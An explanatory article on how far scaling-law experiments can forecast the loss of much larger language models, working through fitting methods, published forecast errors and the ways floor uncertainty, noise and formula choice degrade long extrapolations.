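# How many model generations ahead scaling experiments can forecast

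## What is a scaling experiment, and what counts as a model generation?

A scaling experiment is a series of small training runs that an AI developer uses to forecast the result of a much larger one. Developers use the method mostly for large language models, which learn by predicting text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The largest models are very expensive to train, and a developer who chooses a poor design may not find out until most of the money is spent. Small models with the same design cost a tiny fraction as much. Their results tend to lie on a smooth curve, which the developer can extend to the size of model it wants to build. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) describes such curves as useful guides for reducing the risk of expensive runs.

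Heads of AI companies have cited smooth curves when predicting what AI will be able to do in some later year, so how far a developer can extend the curve matters outside the laboratories too. That distance depends on what the curve measures and on what separates one model from the next.

### Loss, compute and the power law

A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To compute the loss, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, takes the negative of its logarithm, and averages over a long text:

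L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. The pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, usually on text held back from training, so lower is better. The loss would be zero if the model predicted every token correctly with complete certainty, and about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) if it gave every correct token a probability of one in ten.

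Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). A standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens thus needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

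Loss falls as compute rises, and it does so with surprising regularity. Kaplan and colleagues trained a large suite of language models in 2020 and found, as Goldstein recounts in *Scaling laws*, that test loss follows a power law in parameters, in tokens and in compute. A scaling law is a fitted curve of this kind. For compute it takes the form

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which no amount of extra scale would remove because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The rest, L − E, is the excess loss, which shrinks as a power of compute. The coefficient A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls.

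People draw these laws as straight lines because taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α·log C, which is a line with slope −α. On log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the excess loss therefore falls in a straight line. The total loss curves and levels off as it nears the floor.

Zhao and Ren (2026) explain how to interpret the slope in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. Ten times the compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−α), and halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. With an illustrative exponent of 0.1, a tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the excess loss, a hundredfold increase removes a little over a third, and halving it takes 1,024 times the compute. When the exponent is small, reducing the loss takes far more compute, but the loss also changes slowly enough to follow.

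Parameters and tokens can have separate terms. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, use the common form, which they credit to Hoffmann and colleagues (2022):

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The parameter term is the loss due to the model being too small, and the token term is the loss due to its having seen too little text. A and α have different values here from those in the compute formula. The compute formula follows from this one if a developer divides a fixed budget C ≈ 6ND between model size and text so as to get the lowest loss. At the best division, using a slightly larger model and slightly fewer tokens leaves the loss unchanged, which requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The two terms therefore keep a constant ratio as the budget grows, and both shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is the compute law with αβ/(α+β) as its exponent. If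 α and β were both 0.2, the exponent for compute would be 0.1. A developer who divides the budget differently, perhaps to get a small model that is cheap to run, will be on a different curve.

### From small runs to a forecast

A scaling ladder is a series of small training runs of increasing size that all use the same recipe. The developer fits a scaling law to the results. The recipe is everything that stays the same across runs: the data mixture, the architecture (the model's internal layout), the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), the training schedule, and the post-training method (any training after pretraining).

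A scaling experiment must first fix the recipe. Choshen and colleagues define a model family as a set of models that differ only in parameter count and number of training tokens, so even the computer code has to stay the same. They point to Pythia, a family of openly released models, whose developers corrected inconsistencies in their code and ended up with two versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The losses of the two versions differ by 40%.

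Suppose the developer then trains four models using 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and they reach losses of 2.80, 2.59, 2.43 and 2.30. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, first by 0.21, then by 0.16 and then by 0.13. The developer fits the curve by adjusting E, A and α to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the measured losses. The fit gives a floor of 1.8 and an exponent of 0.1.

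At 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times the largest run on the ladder, the forecast is an excess loss of 0.32 and a total loss of 2.12. The developer then trains the big model and compares its actual loss with the forecast. OpenAI used this procedure to forecast GPT-4's final loss.

No run on a real ladder reaches the floor, so the developer has to infer it from how the steps shrink. In the invented example, ignoring the floor and drawing a straight line through the last two losses on log-log axes would have predicted 2.06 instead of 2.12, understating the excess loss by about a sixth. Real measurements are also noisy. Choshen and colleagues report that changing only the random starting values of the parameters can move the loss by up to 4%. On a loss of 2.30, that would be 0.09, half of the improvement forecast in the example. Because of this noise, they find that several small models are sometimes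 more useful than one large one, and that it helps to fit the curve to losses recorded during each run as well as at its end, after discarding about the first tenth of the run.

The fitted numbers are specific to the recipe that produced them. Zhao and Ren write that an exponent describes the measured model family over its fitted interval, and that a new data distribution or training protocol can change both the slope and the floor. Choshen and colleagues found that all five fitted constants often differ dramatically across the families in their collection of 485 models. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) note that studies vary in the equation, the training setup and the fitting method, that each of these may affect the fitted law, and that published studies have disagreed even on the best ratio of tokens to parameters. A ladder therefore forecasts the loss to expect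 if the developer uses the same recipe with more compute.

### Three meanings of "generation"

The distance such a forecast covers is a multiple of compute. Most people outside the laboratories count in model generations instead, and "generation" has at least three meanings. It can mean a multiple of compute, a change of recipe, or the time between one flagship model and its successor. The distinction hardly mattered for OpenAI's early GPT models, because each new version used much more compute and new methods, and came a year or more after the last.

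The compute estimates for these models come from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives the figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4, *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives the figure for GPT-3, and Epoch AI's table of large models gives the figure for GPT-4.5.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Step from the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
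| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 × 10^21 | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | about 3 × 10^23 | about 150 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | about 70 times |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 6 × 10^25, very uncertain | 3 times on this figure, perhaps 10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no figure; probably less than GPT-4.5 | below 1 |

Compute grew 10,000-fold over the two generations from GPT-2 to GPT-4, an average of 100-fold per generation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also gives a figure of around 100-fold for each whole-number GPT generation except GPT-5.

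Others use "generation" for a smaller increase in compute. In an essay from early 2025, Epoch AI used "next generation" for models with somewhat more than ten times the compute of GPT-4, and it put the step from xAI's Grok 2 to Grok 3 at 10 to 15 times. A full version number can therefore represent a much smaller increase in compute at one company than at another. GPT-4.5 fits the older convention of 100 times the compute per full version number, at least in intention. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the team was aiming for "another 10x jump", which is half of a 100-fold increase on a logarithmic scale.

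It is hard to say whether GPT-4.5 was trained with ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch rates its own figure as low-precision and seems to have inferred it from benchmark scores, a method that misses by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute is known. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch started from the hardware instead, because it had better evidence for that. It estimated that training used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, as Epoch assumes elsewhere, training used between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 6 to 27 times as much as GPT-4. Ten times is well within that range, and the table's figure is probably too low.

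GPT-5 was a new generation in the recipe sense but probably not in the compute sense. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining if it had followed the old pattern. Epoch thinks OpenAI likely used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, though the exact numbers are uncertain. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a post reproduced on the web page *GPT 5* that GPT-4.5 would be the company's last model without chain of thought, the practice of writing out intermediate reasoning before answering. GPT-5 was to incorporate o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models.

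Epoch explains that until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New post-training techniques for reasoning models then allowed roughly the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, by Epoch's rough estimate. For example, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million and still spend only $2 million on post-training. According to Epoch, applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and more months than OpenAI could manage with competitors close behind. This explanation covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

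GPT-5 was still a large improvement for users. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon: the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need for them. Using the figures available when GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5's time horizon at a 50% success rate was 25 times that of GPT-4, compared with a 36-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Time horizon is one measure among many, but anyone who judged whether GPT-5 was a new generation by its abilities would have reached a different answer from someone who judged by compute.

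Model generations no longer come at regular intervals either. GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3, but GPT-5 came less than six months after Altman announced that GPT-4.5 would be next. Compute grows far too slowly to increase a hundredfold in six months. Epoch found that the compute of leading models grew by 4 to 5 times a year up to May 2024, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes about three years. A company that followed this trend and replaced its flagship every six months would only about double its compute each time. Many of the best models fell below the trend. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

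From here on, one generation means a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. We measure the span of a ladder in compute, so this definition lets us compare an experiment's span with the gap a forecast has to cross. Two generations are a factor of 10,000, the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When we mean a new recipe or a number of months, we say that instead.

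## How accurately has the next model's loss been predicted?

The best published forecasts of a large model's loss have come within 1% of the actual loss. Those models were trained with roughly 100 to 300 times as much compute as the largest run used to make the forecast, which is one generation or slightly more. The most famous forecast, OpenAI's for GPT-4, covered two generations, but OpenAI never said how large its error was.

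### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI described the forecast in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023. It fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

to a series of smaller models trained with the same methods as GPT-4. This is the usual scaling law in other letters: c is the floor, and b is the exponent with its minus sign included. OpenAI wrote that the smaller models used at most 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. The wording is loose, but its graph shows runs far smaller than that, so the figure has to refer to the largest of them. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, also takes it to mean a 10,000-fold extrapolation. On Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, the largest of the small models used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-2.

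OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, so GPT-4 could not have memorized it. The test was fair but narrow, because the scaling law's floor and exponent both depend on the text, and a good forecast for one company's code may not carry over to prose.

OpenAI said that it made the prediction shortly after the run started and used no partial results. Choshen and colleagues found that one can generally estimate a model's final loss from about a third of the way through training, so a forecast made halfway through would have been much easier. OpenAI published the forecast and the result together, so outsiders can't independently confirm when it made the forecast.

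The report describes the accuracy as high and gives no number for it. On the graph, GPT-4 sits very close to the fitted line, but the vertical axis runs from 1 to 6 bits per word, and a miss of 1% would be too small to see. OpenAI also left out the fitted constants and showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. It did not say whether earlier forecasts had failed, or how many recipes it had dropped because they scaled badly. Xiao writes that the techniques and conditions behind such accurate extrapolation remain unclear. The GPT-4 forecast therefore shows that an extrapolation over two generations can come out close, and leaves open how close it came and how often such attempts fail. (OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's coding ability, which is a different kind of target.)

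### Forecasts with published errors

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford in 2024, publishes its forecasts before the runs that test them. For a series of models called Delphi, the team fitted a scaling law to runs of up to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. They used it to forecast the final loss of a 10^23 FLOP run, which trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page that accompanies one of the smaller models.

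Delphi models use all their parameters on every token. The team then switched to mixture-of-experts models, which save compute by sending each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. Marin's first large mixture-of-experts model had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active for any one token, and again used about 10^23 FLOP. Backlist reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) that the run beat its preregistered loss of 2.252. Hall, in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), puts the result within 1% of the forecast. If both are right, the final loss was between 2.23 and 2.25. Another mixture-of-experts model, Snowball, trained on ten times as much text and also finished within 1% of its target, as Dial reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026).

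Marin's largest forecast is harder to score. In August 2026 the project began training a model with 535 billion parameters. A Chinese news report, Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), gives the planned compute as about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP and describes a series of four smaller models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, that together used about 1% as much compute. The team publicly predicted the large model's final score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on text from many sources, using runs 300 times smaller. Hall wrote in early September that the run was in line with the predictions, and pretraining ended on 5 November.

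However, the recipe changed during the run. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, called the forecast a "lower bound on performance" in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) because the team meant to keep improving the model as it trained. Dial's graph of the run marks an update to the data mixture and two increases in the length of text the model takes in at once. If the model does better than forecast, the cause could be these changes or an error in the fitted curve, and the final score alone is not enough to tell which.

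The most complete record of prediction errors comes from particle physics. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained models to sort jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of high-energy collisions, into 210 classes. The loss is calculated as it is for text, with the correct class in place of the correct token. They trained models at 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, using ten budgets of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP. For each combination, they tried different learning rates (how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step) and random seeds, and kept the run with the lowest loss. They fitted the law with separate terms for parameters and data, then trained five larger models.

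| Parameters | Compute, as a multiple of the largest fitted run | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The average error was 0.26%. The largest, 0.66%, was for the model nearest to the ladder, so the error did not grow with distance from the ladder over this range. But the measured loss fell by only 3.5% from the smallest model to the largest, and guessing 0.77 for all five would have been within about 2%. The fitted law was clearly more accurate than that guess, though its largest error, 0.0052 in absolute terms, was nearly a fifth of the whole improvement across the five models.

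Uslu and colleagues measured loss on the training data, which slightly complicates the comparison. The ladder runs used each jet at most once, while the five larger models made about 2.8 passes through the data, so part of their loss comes from repeated jets. The forecasts were good, but they did not determine the law's constants. Loss floors from 0 to about 0.2 fitted the ladder almost equally well. The choice of floor makes little difference to the forecast at 113 times the compute, but it could make a large difference at much larger scales.

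### Two forecasts that failed

Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had much less success with language models. He compared a baseline recipe with a modified one that had shown lower loss in small runs. Among other changes, the modified recipe rescaled the gradients, which the optimizer uses to adjust each parameter. For each recipe, he fitted a power law plus a constant to five runs of up to 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The modified recipe's loss departed from its predicted curve at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and the baseline's at about 10^21. Xiao counts these as failures at 10-fold and 30-fold extrapolation.

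He gives no percentage for either miss. He says the fits captured the overall trend, but they were too imprecise for choosing between the recipes. According to the fitted curves, the baseline would overtake the modified recipe at 4 to 5 × 10^21 FLOP. It did so at 2 to 3 × 10^20, less than a tenth of the predicted compute. A developer who used the curves to plan a run of 10^21 FLOP would have picked the modified recipe, which was the worse one at that scale.

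These fits failed at 10-fold and 30-fold, while others held at 113-fold and 300-fold. The method may be part of the reason, since Xiao calls it naive and fitted three constants to five points, where Uslu and colleagues had 136. Tuning probably matters too. Uslu and colleagues searched for a good learning rate at every point on their ladder, and the Delphi recipe has a rule that adjusts the learning rate as training gets longer. In a separate experiment, Xiao shows that a poor learning-rate rule can go unnoticed in narrow models. A constant learning rate gave almost the same loss as one that shrank with model width up to a width of 1,024, but did increasingly worse beyond that. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Xiao had searched for good learning rates before comparing the two recipes, and he could not say why the modified one fell behind.

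Marin's engineers worked hard to find such problems before launch. Dial describes a small run that looked fine until the team raised one learning rate by a factor of 1.2, after which the gradients showed growing spikes, so the team changed the recipe. In another case, the loss blew up during long training without a penalty on very large outputs, so the team kept the penalty. The accuracy of Marin's forecasts therefore depends partly on how well the team builds models that follow a smooth curve.

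Random noise also limits accuracy. Changing only the random seed can shift the loss by up to 4%, so no curve could reliably predict the loss to within 1% for the noisiest models that Choshen and colleagues studied. Marin's error was only 0.2%, so either its Delphi runs are far more repeatable than those models' runs or the team was partly lucky. Marin has released its runs at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP with multiple seeds, so others can check.

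### How much compute a 1% error represents

Most of a large model's loss is the floor, so a 1% error in predicting the total loss can be a large fraction of the excess loss, which is the only part the developer is paying to reduce.

Suppose a model's forecast loss is 1.89, made up of a floor of 1.69, the value Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for language models in 2022, and an excess loss of 0.20. Suppose also that the exponent is 0.154, which follows from Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents for parameters and tokens, quoted by Uslu and colleagues as 0.34 and 0.28: 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) = 0.154. If the model's total loss finishes 1% above the forecast, or about 0.019 higher, its excess loss is 0.219, which is 9.5% more than forecast.

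To turn this into compute, solve the scaling law for C:

C = (A / (L − E))^(1/α)

The coefficient A cancels when we divide the compute that goes with one loss by the compute that goes with the other, which leaves

(0.219 / 0.20)^(1/0.154) ≈ 1.8

The model has ended up with the loss that the fitted law gives for a run 1.8 times smaller. If the run cost $180 million, a run costing $100 million should have been enough to reach the same loss. Other errors convert in the same way:

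| Actual loss above forecast | Extra excess loss | Equivalent error in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.9% | 1.13-fold |
| 0.5% | 4.7% | 1.35-fold |
| 1% | 9.5% | 1.8-fold |
| 2% | 19% | 3.1-fold |
| 4% | 38% | 8-fold |

The closer a model is to the floor, the larger the error in compute that a given percentage error in loss represents. At an excess loss of 1.0, which a much smaller model might have, a 1% error in total loss is only a 1.2-fold error in compute. A laboratory that keeps its forecasts within 1% as its models improve is therefore getting less accurate when measured in compute.

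A forecast's error is easier to judge when compared with the error of a forecast made without a scaling law. With the same exponent, 300 times more compute cuts the excess loss from 0.48 to 0.20, and the total loss from 2.17 to 1.89. Predicting no improvement over the largest small run would be wrong by 15%. A forecast that misses by 1% has captured about fourteen-fifteenths of the improvement, which is good but much less impressive than "99% accurate" suggests. Choshen and colleagues found that a single model from a new family, combined with a scaling law from a different family, is sometimes enough for an accurate estimate.

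The physics forecasts also look different when their errors are converted to compute. Between the two largest models, about three times as much compute lowered the loss by 0.0051. The forecast for the largest model was too low by 0.0016, or 0.22%, which is about the difference that 1.4 times as much compute would make.

A forecast with a 1.8-fold error can be accurate enough to show that a large run is likely to work, but too rough to show which version of the recipe to use. Hall reports that Marin's 129-billion-parameter model achieved a theoretical 6.7-fold speedup over the Delphi recipe, and a 1.8-fold error would not hide a gain of that size. The same error would easily hide a change that saves 20% of the compute, and it could make the worse of two similar recipes look better.

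### Which forecasts become public

Laboratories have much more reason to publish forecasts that came true than forecasts that failed. Suppose half of all forecasts miss by more than 1%. A laboratory that makes four independent forecasts then has a 94% chance of getting at least one within 1%, and readers who see only that one will think the method far more reliable than it is. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far this applies to GPT-4, because OpenAI did not publish its other attempts. Selection can also favor failures. Xiao was writing about methods that stop working at scale, so his two failures are no better a guide to the usual error than OpenAI's success.

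Preregistration removes part of the problem because everyone can see a public forecast fail, but it does not make the recipes a random sample. Dial writes that a preregistered forecast only means something if the team tunes it and launches an architecture that it trusts to scale predictably. For the 535-billion-parameter model, a design very different from the two earlier mixture-of-experts models could not have relied on the evidence that those runs were stable, so it needed larger advantages elsewhere to be worth choosing. This caution is sensible when a failed run would waste months of work, but it means that Marin's errors of 0.2% and 1% apply to recipes chosen for their predictability. Forecasts for a more experimental recipe would probably be less accurate.

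Commercial secrecy limits the evidence further. OpenAI has since published internal loss measurements for a series of its models as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the decision to publish took some thought because the numbers give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Outsiders can fit curves to these losses after the fact, but to judge how often OpenAI's forecasts were right, they would also need the predictions it made before each run, including runs it abandoned.

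## How does the error grow with distance from the experiments?

Li and colleagues surveyed 51 studies and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a fitted scaling law can be extended and still be accurate. Hardly any published forecasts reach past one model generation, which is too few to settle the question.

We can still calculate how the main sources of error change with distance. Random noise in the small runs adds little error even three generations ahead. Uncertainty about the floor barely affects a forecast one generation ahead, but it can make a forecast two or three generations ahead useless for planning compute. A wrong formula or a biased fitting procedure can have a small or large effect, depending mainly on whether it changes the slope of the curve.

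### Noise in the small runs

Suppose a developer knows the floor exactly and the excess loss really does follow a power law. On log-log axes, fitting the law is then ordinary linear regression. If each run's log excess loss has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the fitted line at a point x is

SE = σ · √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here n is the number of runs, x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, x̄ is the average of x over the ladder, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the runs from x̄. The 1/n term reflects uncertainty about the height of the line, and the other term reflects uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further the forecast is from the middle of the ladder.

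For five runs at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, the average x̄ is 20, and Sxx is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. For a forecast at 10^24 FLOP, the square root is √(1/5 + 4²/10) = √1.8, or about 1.3.

| Forecast at | Distance beyond the largest run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | none | 0.8σ |
| 10^24 FLOP | one generation | 1.3σ |
| 10^26 FLOP | two generations | 1.9σ |
| 10^28 FLOP | three generations | 2.6σ |

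Each generation multiplies compute by 100 but adds only about 0.6σ to the error. If σ is 1% of the excess loss, the forecast for 10^28 FLOP has a standard error of 2.6% of the excess loss. With an exponent of 0.15, this is equivalent to a 1.2-fold error in compute. Most developers would accept that error when forecasting a model a million times larger than any they had trained.

The formula follows from the fact that a regression forecast is a weighted sum of the measurements. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the weight of run j as

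h(j) = 1/n + (x − x̄)(x(j) − x̄)/Sxx

For the forecast at 10^28 FLOP, the weights of the five runs, from smallest to largest, are −1.4, −0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which for these weights is again 2.6. The smallest and largest runs matter most. A 1% error in the excess loss of the largest run moves the forecast by 1.8%, while the same error in the middle run moves it by 0.2%.

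The negative weights matter because errors in small runs are often systematic. A poorly tuned model has a higher loss than it should, and Lourie and colleagues' experiments show that small models are harder to tune than large ones. If the smallest run's excess loss is 5% too high, the fitted line is too steep and the forecast for 10^28 FLOP comes out about 7% too low, so the developer would expect a better model than it gets. Repeating the small run with the same settings would not help, because every repeat would be wrong in the same direction.

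### The unknown floor

In practice, the developer has to estimate the floor from the same runs as the slope. Over a short range, a higher floor with a steeper slope can produce almost the same curve as a lower floor with a gentler slope. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models trained on images and text, had six points per system, spread over a roughly tenfold range of compute. It reports that the floor traded off strongly against the slope. Early scaling laws avoided the problem by implicitly setting the floor to zero, but this biased their exponents, according to *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*.

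Two invented curves show how much this can matter. Curve A has a floor of 1.7, an exponent of 0.15 and an excess loss of 1.0 at 10^20 FLOP. Curve B has a floor of 1.8 and the same losses as A at 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. Its excess loss therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.401 over a hundredfold increase in compute, which requires an exponent of log(0.9/0.401)/log(100), or about 0.175.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss on curve A | Loss on curve B | Gap | Compute B needs to match A's loss |
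|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.700 | 2.700 | 0 | the same |
| 10^21 | 2.408 | 2.401 | 0.3% | slightly less |
| 10^22 | 2.201 | 2.201 | 0 | the same |
| 10^24 | 1.951 | 1.979 | 1.4% | 2.6 times as much |
| 10^26 | 1.826 | 1.880 | 2.9% | about 600 times as much |
| 10^28 | 1.763 | 1.836 | 4.1% | no amount is enough |

The last column is calculated from the excess loss B would need to match A. At 10^26 FLOP, A's loss is 1.826, which is 0.026 above B's floor of 1.8. B's excess loss at that compute is 0.080, or 3.08 times as high, and closing the gap would take 3.08^(1/0.175), or about 600, times as much compute. At 10^28 FLOP, A's loss is below 1.8, so a model on curve B could never reach it.

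The gap in loss grows slowly, from 1.4% to 2.9% to 4.1%, but the gap in compute grows much faster because both curves are flattening. A developer who only wants to know the loss of a run at 10^26 FLOP might accept a 3% error. But anyone trying to predict how much compute a given loss requires, or when it will become affordable, would learn almost nothing. Even 3% is large compared with the gains at that scale. Between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, A's loss falls by 0.125, and the gap between the curves at the end is 0.054. One generation later, the gap is larger than the improvement from the last hundredfold increase in compute.

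Whether a developer can tell A from B depends on noise. If random seeds move each loss by 1%, the developer would need dozens of runs at each of the three sizes to detect a 0.3% difference at the middle size. If seeds move it by only 0.1%, one run at each size might be enough. Noise in the small runs hardly mattered when the floor was known, but it now determines how well the developer can estimate the floor.

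*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) looked for curves like A and B in four real ladders from earlier studies. The standard fitting method starts from many combinations of constants, improves each of them step by step, and keeps the best. For each ladder, the paper searched for other combinations that fitted the data at least as well as the one this method returned, and picked those with the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest run's compute. Between these two fits, the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 on one ladder and up to 146 on another.

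Part of that spread arises because the standard method often misses the best fit. Its fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, so a better search would rule out some of the alternatives. But on an artificial ladder, two fits within 1% of the best possible disagreed by a factor of 75. These are extremes, and a typical fit should do better. With the constants used earlier to convert a 1% error into compute, a 14-fold range corresponds to a range of very roughly 4% in total loss. Marin's forecasts at similar distances were within 1%, but other fits that matched the small runs equally well could have given much worse forecasts.

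### A biased procedure

A fit can also be wrong when the data are perfect. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* examines a popular method for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text. Hoffmann and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for a model called Chinchilla, and DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have used it. At each of several compute budgets, the developer trains models of different sizes, giving the larger ones less text. The losses form a U shape when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The developer fits a parabola to each U and takes its lowest point as the best model size for that budget. The developer then draws a straight line through these best sizes on log-log axes and extends it to find the best size for a much larger budget.

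The U is not exactly a parabola, so unless the exponents for parameters and tokens are equal, the parabola's lowest point misses the true best size by a constant factor. Open Athena simulated this with noiseless losses at budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, using Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, and forecast the best number of tokens at 10^24 FLOP. With model sizes from an eighth to eight times the best one, the forecast was 3.92 trillion tokens, 2.9% below the true figure of 4.04 trillion. When one exponent was three times the other, the error rose to 14%.

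Errors that multiply every forecast by the same factor do not grow with distance from the experiments. They shift the whole line up or down on log-log axes without changing its slope, so a forecast that is 2.9% too low at 10^24 FLOP is also 2.9% too low at 10^28 FLOP.

The slope, which is the scaling law's exponent, is wrong when the mistake changes with scale. A developer has to choose a range of model sizes to test before knowing which size is best. In another simulation, Open Athena centred that range on the best size at the smallest budget, then let the centre drift until it was off by a factor of three at the largest. That changed the exponent. If the exponent for text is too high by 0.01, the recommended amount of text is 5% too high after one generation, 10% after two and 15% after three.

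The error can be larger on real data. In the paper version of *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) extracted the small-run results that Meta published for Llama 3, its openly released language model. At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the parabola method's estimate of the best amount of training text was about 60% higher than the estimate from fitting the whole law directly to the same runs. Using the higher estimate would waste about 6.5% of the budget, or $1.4 million. The waste is modest because the bottom of the U is fairly flat, so a developer can be far from the best division and still get nearly the best loss. The comparison assumes that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is correct.

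### A wrong formula

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that the formula is wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues simply add a term for parameters to a term for tokens, which implies that the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on how much text it sees. Videau and colleagues, who work at Meta, estimated from a large set of runs how the two interact. They found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. Their alternative raises the sum to a power:

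L(N,D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the old formula. Videau and colleagues fitted both versions to Farseer, a set of runs that other researchers had published, and to SK-Grid, a set of their own. They kept back larger runs to test the forecasts. The figures below are average errors in total loss.

| Runs forecast | Farseer, old formula | Farseer, new formula | SK-Grid, old formula | SK-Grid, new formula |
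|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77% | 0.41% | 0.81% | 0.33% |
| Larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| More text | 1.98% | 0.88% | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Larger models and more text | 2.46% | 2.31% | 5.17% | 0.70% |

The old formula explained 99.2% of the variation in loss within the range of the SK-Grid data. Its error was six times as large on the largest runs, which used about ten times the compute of the biggest run in the main grid. A good fit to the small runs is therefore weak evidence that the formula will hold outside their range.

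The new formula is probably an improvement, but there is little evidence for long forecasts. The tests on the largest runs used only three models on SK-Grid and seven on Farseer, where the two formulas were about equally inaccurate. On Hoffmann and colleagues' original data, the fitted k was closer to 1 and the new formula was no more accurate than the old one.

Changing the formula also changes the fitted floor. On SK-Grid, it was 1.75 with the old formula and 1.14 with the new one. On Farseer, it dropped from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the floor is nearly zero, because none of their runs came close to levelling off. The data therefore determine the total loss but not how much of it is floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports the same difficulty with another set of runs, where the fitted floor was 1.04 for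 a single power law and 0.11 for a curve whose slope can change.

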